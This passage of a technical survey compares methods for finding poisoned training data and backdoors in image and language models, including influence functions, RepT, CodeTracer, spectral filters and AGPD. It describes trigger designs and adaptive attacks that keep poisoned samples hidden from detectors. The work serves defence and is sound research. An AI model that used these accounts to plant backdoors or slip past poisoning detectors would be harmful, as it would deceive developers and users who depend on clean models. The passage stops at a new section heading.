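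Other recent methods look for suspicious samples without a known bad output, and each makes its own assumption. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) targets poisoned data in text summarisation, such as positive documents paired with negative summaries. It assumes poisoned samples have unusually large influence, and ranks training samples by their influence on validation examples. The top 20% of ranked samples contained 87% to 89% of the poison. If 5% of the data were poisoned, only about 22% of those candidates would be poisoned, so a second filter checks their meaning. Summaries that contradict their documents may be harder to learn than a simple trigger, which could explain why the low-loss penalty did not spoil this ranking.

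*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) groups training samples by the direction of their gradients. The method scales all gradients to the same length so that samples with low loss aren't overlooked. It then finds a set of common directions, called atoms, and approximates each gradient by combining a few of them. Rosser applied it to 5,000 examples used to fine-tune a language model with four billion parameters. Of the 500 atoms, only 43 had an average cosine above 0.1 between the gradients of their main samples. The most coherent atoms corresponded to short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions and simple arithmetic.

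Some of these groups affected the model. Shifting the model's parameters along the atom for bulleted lists raised the share of answers containing such lists from 33% to 94%. Samples that share a trigger might well form their own atom, but Rosser planted no backdoors and notes that 5,000 examples may not cover rare behaviours. The result also illustrates a problem with the strongest-feature assumption, because the most coherent groups in ordinary data are harmless, and a rule that deleted them would remove the examples that teach the model arithmetic.

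*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) takes a random sample of real user prompts and measures how training changed the model's internal response to each one. It then compares these changes with the direction in which each training example pushes the model, and clusters the resulting table of similarities. The clusters included formatting changes, longer answers and a group of contaminated training examples, none of which the researchers had to specify beforehand. A reviewer still has to decide which clusters are a problem, and the method would probably miss a backdoor if none of the sampled prompts contained its trigger.

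## Tracing bad outputs in fine-tuned language models

Someone who has seen a language model misbehave can use the bad output as a query to search for the training examples that led to it. This avoids fitting datamodels, which is infeasible for language models because it requires training the model thousands of times. Fine-tuning sets are good for testing this approach because they often contain only a few thousand examples.

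### A backdoor, harmful answers and false facts

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li and colleagues compared their method, RepT (representation gradient tracing), with six methods that use parameter gradients. They fine-tuned three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset, mixed with one of three kinds of poison.

The backdoor dataset had 5,000 examples, 250 of which had the letters "TY" added to the start of the prompt and the sentiment of the answer changed. The harmful dataset mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones. The false-fact dataset mixed 900 ordinary examples with 100 whose answers replaced silver's chemical symbol, Ag, with sodium's, Na. Each query was a new prompt paired with the bad answer.

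The table shows AUPRC on Llama-2-7B. RapidIn is a gradient method that shuffles and compresses gradients to save memory.

| Method | Backdoor | Harmful data | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| DataInf | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| TracIn with layer normalisation | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| RapidIn | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| LESS | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
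| LoGra | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Random ranking | about 0.05 | about 0.05 | about 0.10 |

The gradient methods did little better than chance at finding the poisoned examples behind the backdoor. LESS's top 250 included about 18 poisoned examples on average, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from a random ranking. RepT's top 250 included nearly all 250 poisoned examples. Results were similar on the other two models, where RepT scored 1.00 and no gradient method scored above 0.11.

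### How RepT scores a sample

RepT works with hidden states, the representations that a language model computes for each token at each layer.

1. Choose a layer. On a small set of prompts, measure how similar each layer's hidden states are to those of the layer before, and take the layer where the similarity is lowest. If there is no single lowest point, take the last layer.
2. For each training sample, record H, the hidden state of the last token in the prompt. The model has read the whole prompt by then, so H can carry information about all of it, including a trigger.
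3. Record g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the answer. It shows how that state would have to change to make the answer more likely.
4. Join the two into one signature vector, h = [H, g], do the same for the query, and score the sample by the cosine between the two signatures.

The signature is far smaller than a parameter gradient and takes one backward pass to compute. On Llama-2-7B with LoRA adapters, RepT took 22 minutes, LESS 34 minutes and influence functions 20 hours. When Li and colleagues trained all the model's parameters instead, RepT took 26 minutes and LESS 140 hours. On a 70-billion-parameter model, 98.5% of RepT's top 100 samples were harmful, compared with 38% for LESS.

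The two halves of the signature need not count equally. Writing H′ and g′ for the query's halves, the score is

cos(h, h′) = (H · H′ + g · g′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

If every hidden state had length 10 and every gradient length 1, the hidden states would supply 100/101 of the weight. In an ablation on the harmful data, combining hidden states and gradients worked better than using either alone, so both contributed there. There is no matching ablation for the backdoor, where the hidden states may account for nearly all of the result.

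### Why the gradient methods found the wrong samples

The difference between the three tasks suggests an explanation. All the poisoned examples about silver share a subject with the query, and few ordinary Alpaca examples are likely to mention silver. Harmful examples share a subject and a tone. But a poisoned recipe and a poisoned question about tax share only two letters and the sentiment of the answer. A gradient averaged over the whole answer probably reflects its subject and format much more than the two letters or the sentiment.

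This would also explain why LESS failed on the backdoor, even though it uses cosines, which avoid much of the low-loss penalty. Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalised scores were almost perfect on poisoned film reviews, but the attacker had built that poison around one chosen review, so the query and the poison probably had more in common.

*Concept Influence*, a method from the research organisation FAR.AI, addresses the same problem. Its developers note that keyword search can rival influence methods at tracing facts, because the top-ranked examples often just share words with the query. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on data that included examples of an "evil" character. Plain influence functions picked out topics that were in the queries, such as legal terms, tax relief and food. They then replaced the query's gradient with the gradient of a concept vector, a direction in the model's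 activations that represents the trait. This surfaced conspiracy theories and criminality, and most of that influence came from the planted data. Building such a vector requires knowing which trait to look for, which a single strange output may not reveal.

### Do influence functions work on large models?

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reported influence estimates for models with up to 52 billion parameters that were comparable in accuracy to calculations that require much more compute. This comparison tested how accurately the approximation computes influence, not whether the most influential samples are the ones an attacker planted.

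Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this second question in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* by mixing 20 harmful examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. On Llama-2-7B, the accuracy of a plain product of gradients depended heavily on the share of harmful data. It ranked a harmful example first in 95% of tests when half the data was harmful, 29% when a quarter was, and 0.1% when 8% was. Matching hidden states did so about 98% of the time at every level.

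The rest of the hidden-state ranking was less accurate. When 8% of the training data was harmful, 51% of the top 20 examples were harmful on Llama-2-7B and 16% on Mistral-7B, compared with 8% expected by chance. One correct match at the top can help explain an output, but cleaning a dataset requires finding the other harmful examples too. RepT later did much better on this measure with 5% harmful data, but it was tested on different data, so the method may not account for all of the improvement.

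The same paper tested backdoors with one, three or five triggers. With one trigger, gradient methods recovered 73% to 79% of the samples that shared it, far more than in the "TY" experiment. These triggers made the models produce harmful answers, so the poisoned samples may have had more content in common. With five triggers, the gradient methods recovered 18% to 27%, while hidden states alone recovered 89% to 91%.

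Li and colleagues (2024) offer three explanations for the weak results. One is that fine-tuning may not have reached a minimum, which the derivation of influence functions requires it to do. The other two explanations are less convincing than they first appear.

They argue that with a damping term λ, a small constant added to keep the calculation stable, the inverse Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix:

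(H + λI)⁻¹ ≈ I/λ

In this formula, H is the Hessian. If the approximation holds, influence functions reduce to a plain product of gradients, which fits the nearly identical scores of the two approaches in several tests. The argument relies on the Hessian having low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions. But in a direction with curvature c, the inverse multiplies a gradient by 1/(c + λ), which is close to 1/λ only if c is much smaller than λ. The training gradients may lie mainly in the few directions where c is too large for the approximation to hold.

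They also argue that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning each moved Llama-2's parameters a distance of about 0.13, but only the harmful data raised the attack success rate, by 91 percentage points. But distance ignores direction, which influence functions depend on, and two equally long steps can have opposite effects on a query.

### Attribution or a filter with a query?

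RepT's perfect score on the backdoor may have more to do with the backdoor than with RepT's ability to attribute outputs. The query starts with "TY", as do all 250 poisoned prompts. The fine-tuned model has learned to treat such prompts differently, so their hidden states probably form a cluster apart from the clean ones. If so, RepT only has to return the samples nearest the query. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for the same kind of cluster, so either might have found these samples without a query.

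Li and colleagues did not run a spectral or clustering filter on their data, so the query's contribution is unknown. It could be large, because an instruction dataset has no classes and a filter would have to find the poison amid the variation of the whole dataset. By the variance formula for spectral signatures, a group making up 5% of the data adds 0.05 × 0.95 × D² to the variance along the line between the group means, where D is the distance between them. If clean samples have a variance of 1 in their most variable direction and almost none along that line, D must exceed about 4.6 for the poison to set the direction of greatest variance. A nearest-neighbour search with a triggered query does not have this requirement.

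Some filters for language models don't use hidden states. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues represent each training answer by its distinctive words. They found that poisoned answers form compact clusters because the attacker wants consistent output, while clean answers are scattered. The "TY" data would be a hard test for this filter, since answers on many subjects may share a sentiment but few words.

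Decoys would help show whether a method finds the training samples that caused a bad output or only samples that resemble it. An experimenter could add prompts that start with "TY" but have normal answers. These would weaken the backdoor, so a good attribution method should give them low or negative scores. Only the gradient half of RepT could separate them from poison, because the hidden-state half uses the last prompt token's state, which the model computes before it processes the answer.

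### Harmful data with safe look-alikes

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution on language models, includes a similar test on harmful data. The test mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and uses other unsafe examples as queries. In a second version, the ordinary data also includes unsafe requests with safe answers, such as refusals. Developers add such examples to make models safer.

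The table gives average AUPRC for Llama-3.1-8B. Wildguard and Llama Guard are language models trained to recognise unsafe text, and they need no query.

| Method | Without safe look-alikes | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
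| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Hidden-state similarity fell from first place to well below the two safety classifiers. Jiao and colleagues found that attribution methods often ranked the safe examples near the top, which suggests that these methods had been matching the style and subject of the requests. Deleting the top-ranked examples would remove some of the data that teaches the model to refuse.

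The benchmark did not include RepT, whose gradient half might distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer. The classifiers also have an advantage that wouldn't carry over to other behaviours. They were trained to recognise unsafe text, which wouldn't help them flag "TY".

*DATE-LM* also tested whether methods could trace facts after names in the supporting examples were replaced, for instance Microsoft with Google. On the 8B model, keyword search found 31% of the relevant samples in its top 50, while hidden-state similarity and gradient cosine each found 63%. On a 1B model, LESS found 50% and hidden-state similarity 38%. The large lead of hidden-state similarity in the backdoor tests therefore doesn't extend to every type of query or model.

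### Filtering unsafe data by its influence

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared attribution with safety classifiers at an even lower share of poison in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. They added either 97 unsafe examples from the ToxicChat dataset or 65 from the XSTest-Response dataset to about 41,600 ordinary conversations, along with unsafe requests that had safe answers. By these counts, roughly 0.2% of the data was unsafe.

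DABUF scores training samples by gradient cosine, much as LESS does, but uses a different query. Because harmless words dilute the gradient of a long harmful answer, DABUF's developers ran Llama Guard over the training set, checked the examples it flagged by hand and used the confirmed unsafe ones as the query. DABUF therefore started with some of the unsafe examples already identified, while the classifiers it was compared with did not.

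On ToxicChat, DABUF's AUPRC was 0.52 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.45 for Wildguard and 0.30 for Llama Guard. On XSTest-Response, Wildguard scored 0.86, Llama Guard 0.83 and DABUF 0.74. Pan and colleagues suggest that the classifiers did well there because the examples of explicit harm resembled their training data.

On XSTest-Response, the top 100 samples chosen by DABUF and by Llama Guard each included 57 unsafe ones. When the researchers removed Llama Guard's 100 and retrained Llama-3-8B, the model still gave unsafe answers to 10 of 20 test prompts, the same number as without filtering. When they removed DABUF's 100 instead, it gave only one unsafe answer. DABUF may have picked the unsafe samples that most affected the model's answers, which precision and recall don't measure. But the test used only 20 prompts, and the results were much closer on ToxicChat, where 26 of 30 answers were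 unsafe after filtering with DABUF and 27 after filtering with Llama Guard.

The researchers also planted a behaviour that safety classifiers aren't built to recognise. They added 150 gender-biased biographies to 10,000 ordinary ones and used 50 biased outputs as queries. DABUF's top 100 contained 61 biased biographies on Llama-3-8B and 67 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 50 for a general text-embedding model.

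Bias here means how much more often the model recognised male physicians as physicians than female ones. On Llama-3-8B, removing the examples DABUF selected lowered this gap only from 0.16 to 0.14, still far above the 0.04 of a model trained without the biased biographies. Removing the examples the embedding model selected raised it to 0.28. On Gemma, DABUF lowered the gap from 0.08 to 0.02, the same as the unbiased model. Attribution can thus find many examples of a behaviour for which no classifier exists, but removing only some of the examples doesn't reliably eliminate the behaviour.

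### CodeTracer

Investigators can also use a bad output as a description of what to search for in the training data. CodeTracer, built for programming assistants and presented in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), needs only the training files and one report of unsafe code (the prompt and the completion). It does not examine the fine-tuned model's parameters or activations.

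1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, summarises the unsafe behaviour and extracts the offending piece of code.
2. A separate code model converts that piece, and every function in every training file, into vectors. Each file's score is the highest cosine between the unsafe piece and any of the file's functions, so harmless code elsewhere in the file does not dilute it.
3. GPT-4.1 reads each of the 500 highest-scoring files and decides whether it shows the same unsafe behaviour.

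The researchers collected more than a million Python files from GitHub and drew 80,000 clean ones for the main fine-tuning set. They added 20 poisoned files, or 140 for an attack that needs seven variants of each. The poisoned files trained the model to write one of three kinds of unsafe code, such as code that renders web templates from unchecked input, which can let an outsider run code on a server.

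The table compares CodeTracer with ten tracing methods and several filters by the share of poisoned files each missed in the web-template case under three attacks. COVERT hides the unsafe code in comments, TrojanPuzzle replaces part of that code with random text in each variant, and this version of CodeBreaker disguises a library's name by assembling it from character codes.

| Method | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle | CodeBreaker |
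|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Step-by-Step | 87% | 100% | 39% |
| Binary Search | 92% | 100% | 72% |
| Context-Cite | 78% | 99% | 76% |
| Self-Citation | 83% | 99% | 59% |
| Poison Forensics | 61% | 68% | 42% |
| RAGForensics | 62% | 74% | 24% |
| TracLLM | 74% | 98% | 58% |
| AttnTrace | 77% | 98% | 59% |
| RAGOrigin | 49% | 83% | 47% |
| K-means filter | 67% | 91% | 82% |
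| Spectral clustering filter | 83% | 72% | 55% |
| CodeTracer | 1% | 3% | 0% |

Across eight attacks and all three unsafe behaviors, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Deleting the files it flagged and retraining reduced the attack success rate from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%. With 8 million clean files, CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the poisoned files. One trace took 47 seconds and cost about 33 cents.

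Most of the ten competing methods were built for other tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence about attribution in the usual sense. All-at-Once, Step-by-Step and Binary Search prompt a language model to find the cause of a failure. Context-Cite, TracLLM and AttnTrace estimate which text in a prompt affected an answer, and RAGForensics and RAGOrigin look for poisoned documents in a search database. Poison Forensics, the tracing tool by Shan and colleagues, did far better in its original tests, where as much as 10% of the training set was poisoned. In this comparison, the figure was usually 0.025%, and the poisoned code closely resembled clean code, so the tool's clusters may not have separated the two.

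Gao, Quan and colleagues left out gradient attribution because providers of large models don't usually keep gradients from training. But static methods need only the final model and the training data, because a provider can use these to compute new gradients. Static methods might well have been slow or inaccurate on this task, but the experiment didn't test them.

CodeTracer's false-positive rate rounds to zero, but it still flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. In the simplest web-template attack, it flagged 40 clean files and nearly all of the 20 poisoned ones, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three unsafe habits are common in ordinary code. Some of the 40 clean files may therefore contain the same flaw by accident and may have helped teach it to the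 model. Those files count as false positives because they weren't planted, but CodeTracer might be right to flag them as sources of the habit.

CodeTracer finds files that resemble the output but doesn't measure whether they affected the model, so it can't show which files caused the output. It would return much the same list for a model that had never trained on those files. In one test, the researchers planted four attacks and asked CodeTracer to trace a completion caused by only one. It missed at most 2% of the files from that attack, and the researchers report a false-positive rate of 0.00. But if each of the other three attacks contributed 20 files, flagging all 60 would raise that rate by less than 0.1 percentage points and could still round to 0.00, so the reported rate doesn't show that CodeTracer identified the one responsible attack.

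### When nobody has seen a bad output

RepT and CodeTracer both depend on someone noticing a bad output and reporting it. If no user ever types "TY", RepT has no bad output to trace. Its AUPRC of 1.00 doesn't measure whether anyone would discover the backdoor.

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) describes a method meant to work without knowledge of the attack. The method computes each training sample's influence on test examples, reverses the sentiment of the text and computes the influence again. It flags samples whose influence stays strong after the reversal. Instead of starting from a bad output, the method relies on the assumption that reversing sentiment should change an ordinary sample's influence.

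In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) search for the bad output itself. They study attacks with no trigger word, in which the model inserts the attacker's content whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing a short verse. The auditor has the versions of the model from before and after fine-tuning but not the fine-tuning data.

Their method first gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and compares their predictions for each next token. If p and q are the two models' probability distributions and m is their average, the difference is

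JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one distribution is from another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is 0 when the two models agree exactly. Harmless fine-tuning also changes predictions, so a large difference alone doesn't indicate poisoning. The method therefore takes the three tasks with the largest average difference, samples answers from both models and looks for words or phrases that only the fine-tuned model uses. It raises an alarm if one of them appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task.

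Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models, with 10 to 50 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones. They report that detection closely tracked attack strength and that clean models caused few false alarms. An auditor who later obtained the training data could use the flagged answers as queries for an attribution method.

The search covers only behaviour that the chosen prompts bring out, and it depends on the attacked task being among the 141. Because it looks for repeated wording, it could miss an attack that changes the sentiment of answers without repeating a phrase. It would also miss the "TY" backdoor, since the prompts would be unlikely to contain the trigger.

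## Results on attacks that break a tool's assumption

A filter can miss poisoned samples because they lack the feature it detects, because the experimenter let it delete too few samples, or because it works poorly with that amount of poison. Only failures from the first cause are evidence about backdoors in general, and published comparisons often don't separate the three.

### Hidden triggers

In a hidden-trigger attack, the poisoned images have correct labels and don't show the trigger, which the attacker reveals only when using the backdoor. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tested the attack on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. They added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones in the target class. Accuracy on triggered images from the other class fell from 98.7% with a clean model to 43.7% with the poisoned one.

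They then gave the spectral-signature filter the label of the poisoned class and let it delete 135 images. In eight of the ten pairs it deleted no poisoned images, and in the other two it deleted 55 and 8. Random deletion would have removed about 15 poisoned images each time, so chance can't explain the eight zeros. The poisoned images must have been near the middle of the class along the direction the filter used for scoring, where scores are lowest.

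The poison made up 11% of the class, which is enough for the filter when the poisoned and clean groups are far apart, so too little poison doesn't explain this result. Saha and colleagues found little separation between the two groups, which may be partly because they trained only the network's last layer. Tran and colleagues had expected training to strengthen the features that respond to a trigger, which can't happen in layers that aren't trained. In a variant of the experiment, training three layers instead of one weakened the attack, raising accuracy on triggered images from 50% to 65%.

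*PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested older filters on hidden triggers, BadNets and an attack whose trigger works only on images from one class. Spectral signatures, set to delete 15% of the samples, removed between 0 and 174 of 400 poisoned images in ten ImageNet pairs. On three pairs of traffic signs, it removed 105, 23 and 215 of 800. The paper doesn't say which of the three attacks these counts come from.

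The deletion quota partly explains the ImageNet result. The target class held 800 clean and 400 poisoned images, so if the filter deleted 15% of each class, it could remove at most 180 poisoned images. In the best pair, 174 of those 180 deletions would have been correct. The backdoor still worked on 83% of triggered images after retraining, because 226 poisoned images remained. The filter did fail on traffic signs, where it removed 14% of the poison overall, about what random deletion would achieve.

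Activation clustering also did badly in this study, but hidden triggers were not the main reason, because it was weak against every attack. With a silhouette threshold of 0.10, it flagged 50% of the poisoned ImageNet classes and 40% of the clean ones under the hidden-trigger attack. Under BadNets, the simplest of the three attacks, it flagged 51% and 38%.

Wang and colleagues also detected hidden-trigger poison with their own filter, which assumes that poisoned and clean representations lie near different linear subspaces, even when they don't form separate clusters. On ImageNet, it found 96% of the poison and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean images in the class. On traffic signs, it found 98%, with a false-alarm rate of 12%.

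### Triggers in image frequencies

Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, studied triggers that change some of an image's frequencies and are invisible to a person. When they poisoned 0.4% of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 91% to 96% of triggered images for three of their networks.

Activation clustering found no separable clusters in two networks at a poison rate of 0.4% or in a third at 1%. No class's silhouette score stood out from the rest. Spectral signatures did somewhat better, finding 6%, 45% and 33% of the poisoned samples in three networks at 0.4%.

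These failures may be due more to the small amount of poison than to the kind of trigger. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 0.4% is 200 images, or about 4% of the target class. At a similar share, spectral signatures caught 41% of the poison in Hayase and colleagues' one-pixel attack. The results of 45% and 33% for the frequency trigger are close to that, although the networks differ. Showing that the frequency trigger caused the failures would require testing a visible trigger on the same network at the same rate.

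### Poison that stays mixed with clean data

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran four filters on six existing attacks and on two new ones designed to keep poisoned and clean representations mixed together. Each attack used 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images to teach the model the attacker's label. One of the filters, SCAn, tests whether two bell-shaped groups describe a class better than one.

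The table shows the share of those images that each filter removed.

| Filter | Six existing attacks | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 7% | 0% |

The clearest result is for SPECTRE, which removed nearly all the poison in every existing attack but almost none in the two new ones, with the same network and amount of poison. The new backdoors worked on 76.5% and 97.5% of triggered images, and still worked on 69% and 95% after SPECTRE and retraining.

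A model can therefore learn a reliable backdoor without separating the poisoned samples clearly enough for these filters, even though Qi and colleagues found separation in all six existing attacks they examined. A clean result from SPECTRE can't rule out a backdoor. A better filter might still detect some poisoned samples, because a small difference between poisoned and clean samples remained when the researchers used the true labels to look for the best dividing line.

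The new attacks became much easier to detect as the number of poisoned images grew to 1,000, presumably because the model learned a strong response to the trigger anyway. Using less poison did not by itself hide an ordinary attack. SPECTRE still found 84% of the poisoned images when a standard blended-image attack used only 50.

### AGPD on twelve attacks

AGPD, the 2025 filter based on gradient directions, was a response to this weakness. Yuan and colleagues compared it with eight other detectors on twelve attacks. The table gives the percentage of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that five of the methods found in nine of those attacks. ABL (Anti-Backdoor Learning) looks for samples whose loss falls early.

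| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | ABL | AGPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 0 | 17 | 96 | 90 | 90 |
| Blended (faint picture over the image) | 0 | 28 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| SIG (clean-label, wave pattern) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| CTRL (clean-label, trigger varies by image) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| WaNet (warped image) | 0 | 1 | 87 | 19 | 98 |
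| Input-Aware (trigger varies by image) | 0 | 2 | 99 | 0 | 88 |
| TaCT (works on chosen classes only) | 0 | 30 | 100 | 34 | 100 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0 | 24 | 99 | 0 | 89 |
| BadNets, every class a target | 29 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 97 |

No attack defeated every method. The three representation filters could not detect CTRL's poisoned samples, but the model learned the attack early, so ABL caught 90% of them. The model needed more epochs to learn Input-Aware's trigger, and ABL found almost none of the poisoned samples, but SCAn found 99%. A defender who runs filters with different assumptions is therefore better protected than the separate results suggest, but will also get more false alarms.

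Some of the low scores come from the set-up. Activation clustering scored zero on attacks with a single target class, where poison made up about half of that class. When Yuan and colleagues spread BadNets poison over five target classes with the same trigger, it made up roughly a sixth of each class, and activation clustering found 97% of it. SCAn's score fell from 96% to 0%, perhaps because it identifies a target class by how much it differs from the others.

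Spectral signatures again removed a set quota of images. In most of these attacks, 5,000 images were poisoned, and the published rates imply that the filter removed 15% of the target class, or about 1,425 images. It therefore could not have found more than 28.5% of the poison. On Blended it found 28%, so nearly every image it removed was poisoned, even though poison made up only half of the class. Hammoudeh and Lowd identify choosing how much to delete as a common problem for filters that clean training data.

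The choice of attacks doesn't seem to favour AGPD. Yuan and colleagues took their attack settings from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, and included attacks known to defeat other filters. The number of poisoned images is a bigger concern. Most of the attacks used 5,000, but Qi and colleagues designed Adaptive-Blend for about 150 and found that it was already becoming easier to detect at 1,000.

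SCAn found none of the Adaptive-Blend poison in Qi and colleagues' test but 99% in this one. The networks also differed, but the large amount of poison in this test had probably restored the separation that the attack was meant to remove. AGPD's 89% on Adaptive-Blend is therefore weak evidence that it would catch the attack with the amount of poison the attack was designed to use.

Yuan and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates. At 0.5%, AGPD still found around 90% of the poisoned samples under most attacks, while SCAn and activation clustering found almost none. Changing the network to VGG19 reduced SCAn's detection rate from 87% to 0% for WaNet and from 99% to 30% for Adaptive-Blend. AGPD still found nearly all the Adaptive-Blend poison on VGG19, but it wrongly flagged 8% of the clean images, up from 0.3%.

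Two attacks were also designed against AGPD itself. The harder one was a clean-label attack that made poisoned and clean gradients more alike. At the three strengths tested, it had success rates of 12%, 51% and 88%. Standard AGPD missed all the poison at every strength. A modified version, which compares each sample with 200 reference gradients instead of one, found more than 99% of the poison at the two higher strengths and none at the lowest.

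Those detection rates overstate how well the modification worked. In the middle case, it also flagged 11% of the clean images. Its score for the poisoned class was 7.06, slightly below the cut-off of about 7.4 in the main tests, so a defender using that cut-off might have missed the class. The second attack added mislabelled clean images as a distraction and barely affected detection. With 1,000 of these images, AGPD found all the poison, and false alarms rose from 0.02% to 1.8%.

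Both attacks came from the researchers who built the filter, who had less reason than a real attacker to keep looking for a weakness. TellTale's high detection rates call for the same caution, because they show that the attacks its developers ran produced unusual training trajectories, but other backdoors may not.

### An attacker who knows about GAS

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS and FIT, their search for attacked examples, against an attacker who optimised the poison to evade them, and report that the methods remained effective. In their threat model, the attacker may know the clean training data, the training settings and any pretrained starting parameters, but not the random seed that determines the order of training.

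They argue that evasion is hard for an attacker who can add only a few samples, because each must have a strong influence to change the model's prediction, and the method detects strong influence. An attacker who can add many samples can get around this because no single sample needs much influence. An attacker could also use samples with large gradients, which can change the model substantially even when they match the query weakly and so get a low GAS score.

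### Attribution applied to new inputs

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses attribution to flag suspicious inputs to a trained model, rather than to find poisoned training samples. The defender needs the model and a small set of trusted samples on which the model behaves normally, but no training data.

The method asks whether the trusted samples can account for what the model does on a new input:

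1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by taking random steps that stay close to its trained parameters, w.
2. For each copy, measure the loss ℓ on every trusted sample z. Also measure the loss on the new input x, using the original model's own prediction ŷ as the label.
3. Calculate how strongly the two losses rise and fall together across the copies.
4. Average over the trusted samples, and flag the input if the result is low.

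In symbols, the score is

A(x) = average over z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

If a parameter change makes the model worse at recognising wings, its loss should rise on both the trusted photographs of aeroplanes and a new one. An image that the model labels "aeroplane" only because of a trigger depends on other parameters, so the loss on that image should change independently of the loss on the trusted photographs.

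For small changes, the covariance of the two losses is approximately g(z)ᵀ Σ g(x), where g is the gradient and Σ is close to a damped inverse Hessian. This is an influence function between two samples, neither of which has to be in the training set. Using correlation instead of covariance divides out the size of each sample's response, much as GAS divides out gradient length. Otherwise, anomalous inputs would dominate the score because their losses tend to vary more.

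Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared the method with detectors that examine internal representations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's representation is from clean ones, allowing for how much the clean ones vary. The VAE detector trains a network to reconstruct normal representations and flags inputs that the network reconstructs badly. TED uses topological features of the representations. The table gives AUROC for distinguishing triggered inputs from clean ones on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

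| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | VAE | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger phrase | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Trigger depends on meaning | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to hide the backdoor from activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.365 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

All four methods detected the fixed phrase. In the second case, the backdoor activated when a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer, so the model had to infer the person's job from the text. Mahalanobis distance and the VAE fell to about chance, while functional attribution stayed close to perfect. TED kept some of its accuracy, so not every representation-based detector fell to chance.

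The comparison in the third row favors attribution, because the model was trained specifically to defeat detectors that read activations and not to defeat attribution. The result shows that hiding a backdoor from activation-based detectors does not necessarily hide it from attribution. To learn how well functional attribution resists evasion, researchers would need a model trained to make the losses on triggered inputs move with those on trusted samples.

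The gains were smaller on images when there was little poison. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a rating that rewards a lower attack success rate and penalises lost accuracy:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Either fall counts as zero if the figure rises instead, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. With 5% poison, the researchers' best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. With 0.1% poison, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. Weak attacks lower these scores, because no defence can score above 0.6 against a backdoor that works 20% of the time. However, the scores are optimistic because the researchers flagged inputs using the threshold that gave the best rating, which a defender couldn't find without knowing which inputs were triggered.

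A flagged input could also serve as a query for GAS or RepT if a triggered input reaches the model while the detector is running. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test this use.

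## Poison with no visible mark in any one sample

In the earlier tests, each poisoned sample contained something an attacker had added, such as a patch, a faint change to the pixels, two stray letters or a false statement. Two attacks from 2026 work differently. In one, a model picks up a preference from thousands of short, ordinary answers, few of which show any sign of it. In the other, the poisoned samples have almost no effect until somebody adds clean ones.

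### A preference spread over short answers

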